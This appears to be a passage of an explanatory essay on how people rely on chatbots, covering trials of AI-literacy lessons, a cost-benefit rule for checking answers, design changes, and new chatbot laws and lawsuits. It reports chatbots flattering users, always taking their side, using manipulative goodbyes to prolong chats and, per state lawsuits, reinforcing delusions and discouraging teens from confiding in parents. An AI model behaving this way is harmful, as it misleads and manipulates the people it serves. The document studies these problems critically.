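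| A character in a fiction | A good story | Mostly invented things | Entertainment and practice, but not facts or advice |
| A confidant | A quick, patient reply | Only what the user could bear the company to hold | Finding words for a feeling, but not keeping a secret |
| A friend | Friendly, familiar conversation, but not loyalty or permanence | No more than to a confidant | Company for an evening, but not help that needs someone to turn up |

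Treating a chatbot as a tool best fits what we know about it, but the example of Weizenbaum's secretary shows how hard this can be to keep up. People who treat it as a character can feel affection for it without believing anything false, much as readers can love Hermione Granger. Unlike a novel, though, a chatbot can reply and ask the user to stay, so it takes more effort to remember that the character is a pretence.

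Calling a chatbot a "confidant" can mislead people about what they are risking. Some philosophers think that friends build trust by telling each other private things, because each then has something to lose. When someone confides in a chatbot, only the user has anything to lose, which may be part of why it feels easier than confiding in a friend.

People who think of a chatbot as a friend are the most likely to expect too much of it. They may assume it would notice if they were in trouble, or that it will still be there next year. They can enjoy its company without assuming either, especially if they keep copies of any conversations they would hate to lose.

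Problems can also arise when people start using a chatbot for a new purpose but keep their old expectations of it. Someone who has spent an hour joking with a chatbot playing a ship's doctor in a pirate story may ask it whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot may answer in character and with great confidence, so she should ask a pharmacist.

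## Which skills help people rely on chatbots well?

Chatbot users are usually advised to learn where chatbots fail, check claims elsewhere and think for themselves first. Researchers have tested some of this advice by teaching it to some people and not to others. That is a better test than comparing people who already have a skill, such as knowing AI vocabulary, with people who don't. Short lessons and warnings can change what people do, but sometimes they only make people reject more answers, both good and bad. The best-tested method comes from professional fact-checkers, and researchers have tested it mainly on websites.

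### Knowing where chatbots fail

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year pupils in Estonia a text about ChatGPT. For 19 of them, chosen at random, the text also explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. This version took about four minutes to read. All the pupils then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Half of the answers were wrong.

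Pupils who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for those who read the shorter one, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, and that difference was statistically significant. These two error rates add up to 86% with the longer text and 75% with the shorter one, and a lower total means pupils were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In such a small trial this gap may be chance too. But pupils had learned only that ChatGPT makes mistakes, not which puzzles it tends to get wrong, and there is no sign that the lesson helped them judge its answers.

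A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. At the workshop, pupils learned how language models produce text and practised judging replies and improving poor questions. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to type in, and half of these questions left out something important.

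Workshop pupils used the incomplete questions less often than the others (52% versus 67%). When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the replies more accurately and got modestly better final scores. However, school timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker pupils, their absence could have made the workshop look more effective than it was. The workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources.

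People who test a chatbot to learn its weak points may come to trust it more. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for faults in a chatbot. In 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they trusted the chatbot more afterwards, whether or not they had found problems. But a failed search for faults is weak evidence that a chatbot has none, particularly when the person searching doesn't know the right answers.

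A better test is to ask about something one already knows well, because this gives immediate feedback. Such feedback improved people's calibration in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it may not change their behaviour. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that people may revise their stated opinion of an AI system and still rely on it as before.

Knowing more about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people using ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more.

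### Warnings about persuasion and flattery

A short warning can make people less easily swayed by a chatbot's political arguments. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that was instructed to change their views. A randomly chosen group first read that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%) but hardly changed their general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no clear extra benefit.

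The reduction averaged only about 2 points out of 100. This may be why a warning seemed to make no difference in the earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, which was too small to detect an effect of that size. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they can't say how long the protection lasts. They also didn't test whether the warning makes people resist sound arguments.

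In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate lesson in which people acted as a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and picked the replies that human raters would prefer. The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to this lesson or to a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them to give to charity, pressed them for money without a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

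The lesson cut the odds that people went along with the chatbot by 42%. If half would otherwise have done so, the share would fall to about 37%. The result was only just statistically significant, and refusing to give to a charity isn't a sign of good judgement. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61). They seem to have distinguished better between the two, but the lesson may also have changed who paid, so these groups aren't strictly comparable.

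Warnings work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel they had been in, and the chatbot always took their side. Some of them saw a banner above the chat warning that it might validate them "even when you are wrong". Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective than those who saw none, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (SD). But they were about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends. Given the margins of error, the banner could still have had a benefit of up to about 0.2 SD. Adding to the banner that such flattery can harm relationships made no clear difference.

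One possible reason is that a warning about political persuasion helps people keep an opinion they already hold, while heeding a warning about flattery means giving up a comfortable one. People may also believe that chatbots flatter others but not them. The banner didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for.

### Checking elsewhere and opening the source

Professional fact-checkers soon leave an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about whoever runs it, a practice called lateral reading. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources, which used lateral reading and three other methods. On average, the lessons improved people's judgments by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 66th percentile. Lateral reading had the largest effects. But results varied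 so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from slight harm to a very large benefit.

The gains from lessons in checking online information may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned to investigate a news outlet, a method called lateral reading, and others learned to search for a specific claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling reliable information from unreliable, though some of the gains could have been chance. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the one without a lesson, and there was no longer a clear difference between them. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a trial that randomly assigned whole classes across an urban school district, in which students who practised lateral reading in class became significantly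 better at judging online content.

A chatbot's answer is harder to check in this way than a website, because it may mix several sources or name none. The user has to pick out a claim, then find out who else has reported it. Digital Inquiry Group's school lesson *AI Chatbot Claims* teaches this. However, the trials above tested people on websites and news, so the gains may not carry over to chatbots.

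Searching for a claim can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. A search that uses a false story's wording may mainly find pages that repeat it, so it matters who published a page as well as whether it agrees with the story.

Opening the cited source can show that it doesn't support the chatbot's claim, but not whether the source itself is reliable. People seem to open cited sources rarely. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot gave links with its answers, but those links accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened.

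Citations make answers more convincing whether or not anyone reads them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Those who checked more citations tended to trust the answers less. They may have found problems, or they may have been more sceptical to begin with. The experiment doesn't show that teaching people to open sources would make them more accurate, but opening them takes little effort, and sourcing problems were common in the EBU test.

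### Checking as a routine

People can trust a chatbot and still check its answers. In Pyae's survey, 67% of respondents agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it. When asked what they always verified, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. One person wrote that they usually trust a reply if they have supplied the necessary data, but "always check the response". Pyae compares this to proofreading, which careful writers do even when they expect few mistakes.

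Checking answers routinely has an advantage over checking only those that seem wrong, because people are bad at telling which answers are wrong. But the survey shows only that people say they check routinely, and routine checks help only if they are good ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate.

### Thinking first, and asking for the other side

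People who form their own answer before asking a chatbot will at least notice if the two disagree, but this may not be enough to protect them from the chatbot's mistakes. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, and many still gave up correct answers they had been confident about. Because everyone answered first, the experiments can't show whether doing so helped.

Wanting to be right isn't enough either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model chosen because it was usually wrong on the questions. People got 27% right without AI and 9% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised their score with AI only to 16%. The share willing to admit they didn't know was 44% without AI, 3% with it, and 8% with both AI and payment.

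Thinking longer about a chatbot's answers may mainly make people reject more of them, whether right or wrong. In Puppart and Aru's trial, pupils who spent longer on ChatGPT's answers accepted fewer wrong ones (a correlation of −0.41) but rejected more right ones (0.35). The pupils weren't randomly assigned to spend longer, so the extra time may not have caused either result.

A user can check a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel by retelling the story as the other person would. If the chatbot now takes that person's side, the user has little reason to trust its first verdict. In tests, models tended to be less sycophantic when a quarrel was described from the opposing side, and some told both people they were not at fault when each told the story separately. These were tests of models rather than users, so they don't show whether people who learn to retell a quarrel this way handle their quarrels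 better.

There is even less evidence that noticing one's own mood and motives helps. It could, because emotional pressure and requests for reassurance often make chatbots more sycophantic. But the trial of warning banners suggests that people can know a chatbot may be flattering them and still be influenced. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports that participants' trust in chatbots' advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5 over a workshop on AI for mental health, while their general attitude to AI became more favourable. These are questionnaire answers, so they don't show whether anyone went on to use a chatbot differently.

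### When is an answer worth checking?

Nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. The rough rule for choosing what to check can be written as a formula. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking, a check that would catch the error is worthwhile when

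*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that a ticket is refundable. If the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and she would lose $200 by relying on it if it were, her expected loss is 0.05 × $200 = $10. Checking is worthwhile if it takes less than $10 worth of her time, which is 20 minutes if she values her time at $30 an hour. Reading the airline's conditions should take about two minutes.

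Real checks miss some errors. If hers caught only 60% of them, it would be worth $6 instead of $10. It might also lead her to reject a right answer. If that happened with 2% of right answers and cost her $50 each time, the check's value would fall by another $0.95 (0.95 × 0.02 × $50), to about $5.

The main problem with the rule is that users don't know the error rate. If the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, a perfect check of the traveller's answer could be worth $2 to $40. Published test scores don't help much. In their earlier paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85% on a standard test of AI models would mean to an everyday user.

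Personal experience is also a slow way to learn how often a chatbot is wrong. Someone who checks 20 similar answers and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. They would need 59 correct answers in a row to be equally confident that it was below 5%.

A check is worthwhile when the error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by the possible loss. The table assumes that time is worth $30 an hour and that the check would catch any error.

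| Loss if the answer is wrong | Two-minute check ($1) | 20-minute check ($10) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5% | 50% |
| $200 | 0.5% | 5% |
| $20,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The traveller doesn't need to know whether the chatbot is wrong 2% or 10% of the time, because both rates are well above the 0.5% at which a two-minute check becomes worthwhile.

The rule also fails when the loss can't sensibly be valued in money, such as a serious illness, or when it falls on someone else. And it doesn't apply when people use a chatbot for comfort, because there may be no error to catch.

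### A breaking-news claim

Suppose a woman with a baby reads in a family group chat that the city's tap water is unsafe after a fire at a treatment works. Bottled water is cheap and a mistake could be serious, so she uses bottled water while she finds out more.

Someone who receives a message saying her city's water is unsafe can ask a chatbot whether there is a drinking-water notice for the city today. Asking how long the water will be unsafe could mislead the chatbot, because that question assumes the message is true.

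The chatbot answers that the city has advised everyone not to drink tap water, and links to a local newspaper. She opens the article and finds it is about a notice from two years ago. The chatbot's answer now has no support, but the message could still be true.

Experts who spoke to NPR stress that people should assess the underlying sources however their search began. She therefore leaves the chatbot and checks the water company's website, where a notice from that morning covers three districts but not hers. A local radio station has interviewed the company and reports the same three districts. Both reports come from the company, but the interview makes it less likely that she has misread the notice. Social media posts that repeat the family message would not have given her more evidence, even if she had found ten of them.

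If she had found no notice, she would have had to keep using bottled water and look again later, because in the first hours of a story nobody may have had time to confirm or correct it. She sends her family a link to the company's notice so they can see the date and districts for themselves.

### Habits for comfort and company

Spending time with other people has the best evidence of any habit recommended to users of companion chatbots. The evidence comes from the two-week trial in which texting a fellow student made new students less lonely, though the trial doesn't show that every kind of company helps.

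The evidence for limiting use is less direct. In the French trial, a month of personal conversations with a chatbot left people lonelier, which is a reason not to make a habit of such conversations. But the trial doesn't show that a particular limit, such as 20 minutes a day, would help someone who already has that habit.

Experts advise keeping someone besides the chatbot to confide in, though none of the trials described here tested this. The advice still makes sense, because a chatbot has only the information the user gives it, while a friend may notice that the user has lost weight or stopped answering messages.

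### An evening after a quarrel

Suppose a man tells friends at dinner that his partner has lost her job. She goes to bed angry, and at eleven o'clock he opens a chatbot.

Before typing, he asks himself what he wants. He would like to hear that he did nothing wrong, but he also needs to calm down and sleep. A chatbot is better suited to helping him calm down and sleep, since a single conversation can make people feel better for a while. He writes that he is upset after a quarrel, wants help calming down and doesn't want a verdict. He also decides to stop at half past eleven.

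He then writes his own one-sentence account of what happened: "I told people something she wanted to keep private." The chatbot replies that he was only being open with people who care about them both. This is comforting, but he didn't ask for a judgment, and the reply doesn't address what he wrote.

He starts a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, and tells the story as his partner would. This time the chatbot replies that she has every right to feel betrayed. It has now sided with each of them, so he ignores both verdicts. But the second reply suggests that she may have wanted to choose when to tell people, which he hadn't considered.

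At half past eleven the chatbot offers to draft a long message to her. He declines and goes to bed, even though the chatbot says it has one more thought to share. In the morning he apologises for telling their friends and asks what she would like them to know. If she still doesn't want to talk, he can ring a friend who knows them both and might disagree with him. If he had been afraid of his partner, or had thought of harming himself, he should have contacted a person that night.

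The trials support only parts of this routine. Its main safeguard is that he uses the chatbot to calm down and leaves the question of who was right for a conversation with his partner.

### How much can users do alone?

All these skills take effort when people least want to make it. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for librarians, argues that fact-checking methods work but depend on students' willpower. It recommends helping students change their surroundings so that they come across better information. Someone who wants to use a companion app less could similarly turn off its notifications or charge their phone outside the bedroom, though the article doesn't test this.

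Even people who are willing to check a chatbot's answers don't have time to check them all. Someone who gets 30 answers a day and takes two minutes to check each one would spend an hour a day checking, which could use up much of the time the chatbot saves. Children and people who are ill, exhausted or in crisis are likely to find checking hardest, and a bad answer may also harm them most.

Some problems are beyond any user's skill. A person can't see a company's secret instructions to its chatbot, or tell from one conversation that the chatbot would have agreed with whatever she said. Companies can also prevent errors that users would otherwise have to catch one at a time. If a chatbot gives a million answers, cutting its error rate from 5% to 4% prevents 10,000 wrong ones.

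## What can designers and lawmakers do?

A change in a chatbot's design reaches all its users, including those who never check an answer. In experiments, several changes have led people to accept fewer wrong answers, though often with drawbacks, such as more rejected right answers or lower ratings from users. Lawmakers have mostly chosen other measures. New laws in California and New York use notices, time limits, age checks and bans on certain behaviour towards children, and researchers have tested only some of these.

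### Wording that admits doubt

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted them less and agreed with them less often. People also got more questions right because they accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

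General disclaimers affect people's trust less than the wording of the answers does. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem's *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limits did not change how much people trusted it, but less assertive wording did. A general disclaimer is the same on every answer, so it can't help people tell good answers from bad ones.

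Hedging has the same weakness if a chatbot hedges every answer, so designers also need a model that can detect when its answers are likely to be wrong.

### Making people think first

Designers can also delay the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it.

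People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also gave less help to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones who need it most. The system was not a chatbot, and people who can switch to a quicker product may not put up with a delay.

Designers can also build chatbots that ask questions instead of giving advice. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel built one to help students reflect on difficult situations at university, and describe it in *Trust by Design* (2026). They conclude that limiting a chatbot in this way can produce appropriate reliance, but their pilot had four students, only three of whom used the questioning chatbot. It measured how much the students liked the system, not whether they relied on it wisely. The researchers count one student's remark that "you're talking with someone real" as a sign of appropriate trust,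 but it could as easily be a sign of misplaced trust.

### Getting people to open the sources

A chatbot's explanations can lead people to trust wrong answers, because they are convincing even when they are wrong. Giving sources looks more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot also gave sources. Those who clicked the links made better decisions, though this may be because careful people are more likely to click.

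Most people don't click the links in a chatbot's answers. Degachi and colleagues tried to change this by giving a chatbot a personality. They had 57 people read a three-part conversation about coffee and heart health. One part contained an error, and two linked pages had the correct information. Half of the participants saw a friendly chatbot that made jokes, and the rest saw a scientific one that quoted statistics.

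In all, 38 of the 57 (67%) opened no source. People who used the friendly chatbot loaded the source pages more often than those who used the scientific one, but they didn't click on significantly more of the links. The two groups were similar in how often they agreed with the chatbot, how accurately they answered and how much they trusted it.

Even the rise in page loads is doubtful, because four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each. This made the counts vary far more than the researchers' statistical method assumes, which can make a chance difference look like a real effect. A friendly manner also carries a risk, since warmth made people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment more likely to accept wrong answers.

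The best chatbot personality may depend on the reader. People who find health information hard to understand clicked fewer links than those who find it easy when the chatbot was friendly, but more when it was scientific. Each group had so few people that this result justifies a larger experiment but not yet a design rule.

### Less bonding, and more breaks

The best evidence on bonding comes from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. Users became less attached to chatbots with a colder manner and enjoyed them somewhat less, but apparently lost little else. Removing only the most extravagant behaviour may achieve little, though, because moderate warmth had the strongest effect.

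None of the trials described so far compared people who got break reminders with people who didn't. A reminder that appears after hours of continuous use would also do nothing about many of the effects those trials found. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes a day, and their sadness at losing it still grew.

The trials also haven't tested a chatbot that regularly suggests contacting a friend. The wellbeing app Flourish recommends activities with other people, but users in its trial got the rest of the app too, so the trial can't show what effect those recommendations had on their own.

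### Why companies may not want the safer design

Features that make people trust a chatbot too much can also make it popular. People in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment were more inclined to return to a chatbot that always took their side, and people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment disliked the designs that protected them best. A company that picks designs by ratings and time spent will tend to choose ones that encourage too much trust, even if nobody there intends it.

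American states' complaints centre on this conflict. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida argues that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users deepens dependence and encourages paid use, according to Benzinga's *Florida Takes OpenAI to Court*. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, wrote to more than a dozen companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. They asked the companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs*.

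The conflict between companies' interests and users' interests is smaller over longer periods. Warm chatbots lost much of their lead in engagement during Kirk and colleagues' month-long study, and manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to drop the app. A company that judged its designs by how many users stayed for a year would have less reason to use either tactic. But it would still have little reason to help a contented user who had stopped seeing friends.

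### What developers say about emotional reliance

The largest developers now address emotional reliance in their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. It permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Under the constitution, Claude may give emotional support but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

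In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 gave satisfactory replies in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The company also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

These tests score the chatbot's replies, not what happens to users. A model could pass by encouraging users in every conversation to turn to friends, even if they kept talking to the model every night. To measure dependence, a company would have to follow users over time. For example, it could give a new version to a random half of them and ask both halves months later how they were doing.

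OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, as Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). That average is a poor guide to how much time the heaviest users spend. If 98 teenagers in 100 spent 10 minutes a day and the other two spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

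### California's two laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general-purpose chatbot may fit this definition even if its maker doesn't market it as a companion. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

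Under SB 243, a company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think they are talking to a human. It must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is under 18, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

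Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. In a California Legislature analysis that quotes his message, he objected that it could "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people. In September 2026 he signed a compromise, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply only to companies that admit users under 18. The signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires these companies to:

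- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them;
- switch off notifications and long-term memory by default, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes the settings;
- respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by alerting a linked parent or offering a direct connection to a crisis line;
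- take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively and encouraging reliance for emotional support;
- pay for independent safety audits every two years, starting by 2029.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can also sue if a child suffers actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

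Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Successive digests on a CalMatters (2026) page show that they dropped punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including the makers of many small companion apps, are also exempt from the audits until 2032.

In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong explain that the new law repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since most of the replacements don't start until July, a literal reading leaves California with neither the old duties nor most of the new ones for six months. The general AI notice and the crisis procedure still apply during that time.

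### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York already had a law on AI companions that covers users of all ages. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis centre and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to WSHU (2025).

The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 goes much further for minors. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers almost any AI system that holds a continuing conversation, except tools limited to customer service, research or technical help, and businesses' internal tools. From 1 January 2027, these systems may not offer minors any of twelve "unsafe" features. These include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions, implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, giving "personal opinions", using flattery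 or sycophancy, and encouraging secrecy or isolation.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the penalties are up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. The Act doesn't define a violation, so it is unclear whether a thousand flattering replies to one teenager would count as one violation or a thousand.

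One of the twelve bans could make chatbots less safe. It prohibits a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are dangerous, the chatbot apparently can't consider what she said on Monday. California's memory limit, by contrast, exempts information necessary for a child's safety.

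### Rules elsewhere

The table sets out the American laws beside the European Union's AI Act, which covers chatbots as part of a much wider law.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum or standard penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | AI notice, crisis procedure, reminders for known minors | Private suits for losses or $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Age checks, limits for children, risk assessments, audits | $15,000 per affected child, plus private suits | Mostly July 2027 |
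| New York S9051B | Twelve banned features for minors, age checks | $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, bans | No manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2026 |

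The European ban applies to adults as well as children, but a regulator must show that a technique was manipulative or deceptive, that it materially distorted people's behaviour and that significant harm followed or was likely. This would be hard to prove against a chatbot that is merely too agreeable.

China's internet regulator proposed more specific rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. Under the draft, companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and have a person take over a conversation when a user threatens suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

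### The states' lawsuits

States can also act under older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, Levy reports. OpenAI replied that it has built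 protections for children into ChatGPT and wants rules that cover the whole industry.

More suits followed in November. California's attorney general accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and called it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion, Duncan reports in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

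These are still allegations, but such suits can change products without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to new safety measures for young users as part of an $18 billion settlement over social media. Outside researchers rarely see companies' internal research on which features keep people talking, and lawsuits may also force companies to hand it over.

### Objections and replies

Age checks affect everyone, because a company can't pick out children without checking adults. Under New York's Act, a company may offer the restricted features only to users whose ages it has checked, so an adult who refuses a check gets the version for minors. California lets companies either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to all users.

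Critics worry that people will have to prove their age by giving identity documents to companies that already hold their most private conversations. California and New York have tried to limit this. In California, a phone or computer's operating system will send the app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, instead of a document. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data immediately after the check. These rules reduce the privacy risk, but people still have to trust companies to follow them. Checking age is harder in web browsers, where Eichen and Leong expect the methods to include estimating age from a person's face.

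Businesses also argue that vague rules will shut young people out of useful tools. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo about an earlier draft, the Business Council, a New York business group, predicted an effective ban for minors. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, made a narrower point about the signed law, telling LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

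The criticism is fair for parts of New York's list. A chatbot that tells a pupil which of her two essay openings is stronger may be giving a personal opinion, and the Act doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Supporters can reply that the attorney general may issue clarifying rules and that companies can still offer minors a plainer chatbot. California's ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" leaves more room for deserved praise, though someone still has to judge what is disproportionate.

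Vague rules can also conflict with free speech. In the United States, the government usually needs strong reasons to restrict speech because of its content, as a ban on opinions does. Supporters of these laws reply that they regulate the design of a product. American courts haven't settled the question. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. I think bans on sexual content for children and on encouraging self-harm are much easier to defend than a ban on opinions.

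Adults can also argue that they should be free to choose a warm companion even if it does them no measurable good. Both new laws largely allow this because their bans cover only minors, though adults must accept an age check. Lonely adults therefore have little protection beyond crisis procedures, notices and general consumer law. A softer option than a ban would be to make companions less warm and turn off notifications by default for adults, and let them change both settings.

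### Which duties rest on tested measures?

The ban on discouraging breaks has the most direct support, because De Freitas and colleagues' experiment showed that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. The bans on flattery also address an effect shown in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Models differ widely in how often they side with users, so companies can evidently make them do it less.

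The evidence partly supports the bans on chatbots claiming to have emotions or a special relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues varied such behaviour together with jokes and personal interest, so their trial can't isolate which of these affects attachment. Nearly all the experiments on bonding and flattery studied adults, but the bans protect children, who may respond more strongly.

The evidence for AI notices is weaker. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, labelling advice as AI-generated made no clear difference to how much it influenced people. But a notice still prevents people from being deceived into thinking a chatbot is human, which is a good reason to require it whether or not it changes their behaviour.

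The evidence for switching off memory is mixed. Memory made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but giving models a profile of the user made them more likely to agree inappropriately. There is even less evidence on three-hour reminders, the one-hour and two-hour limits, parental alerts and audits, because no trial described here compared children with and without these protections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledges in an analysis that the full effects of turning to AI in place of human connection are unknown.

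Lawmakers don't have to wait for a trial of every measure, particularly when a measure is cheap and the possible harm is a child's death. But they could require companies to find out whether the measures work. From July 2027, companies must report to California how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the figures. The state can't tell from a count of 50,000 referrals, for example, whether a chatbot referred most of the users in danger or a tenth of them, unless it also has an estimate of how many the chatbot missed.
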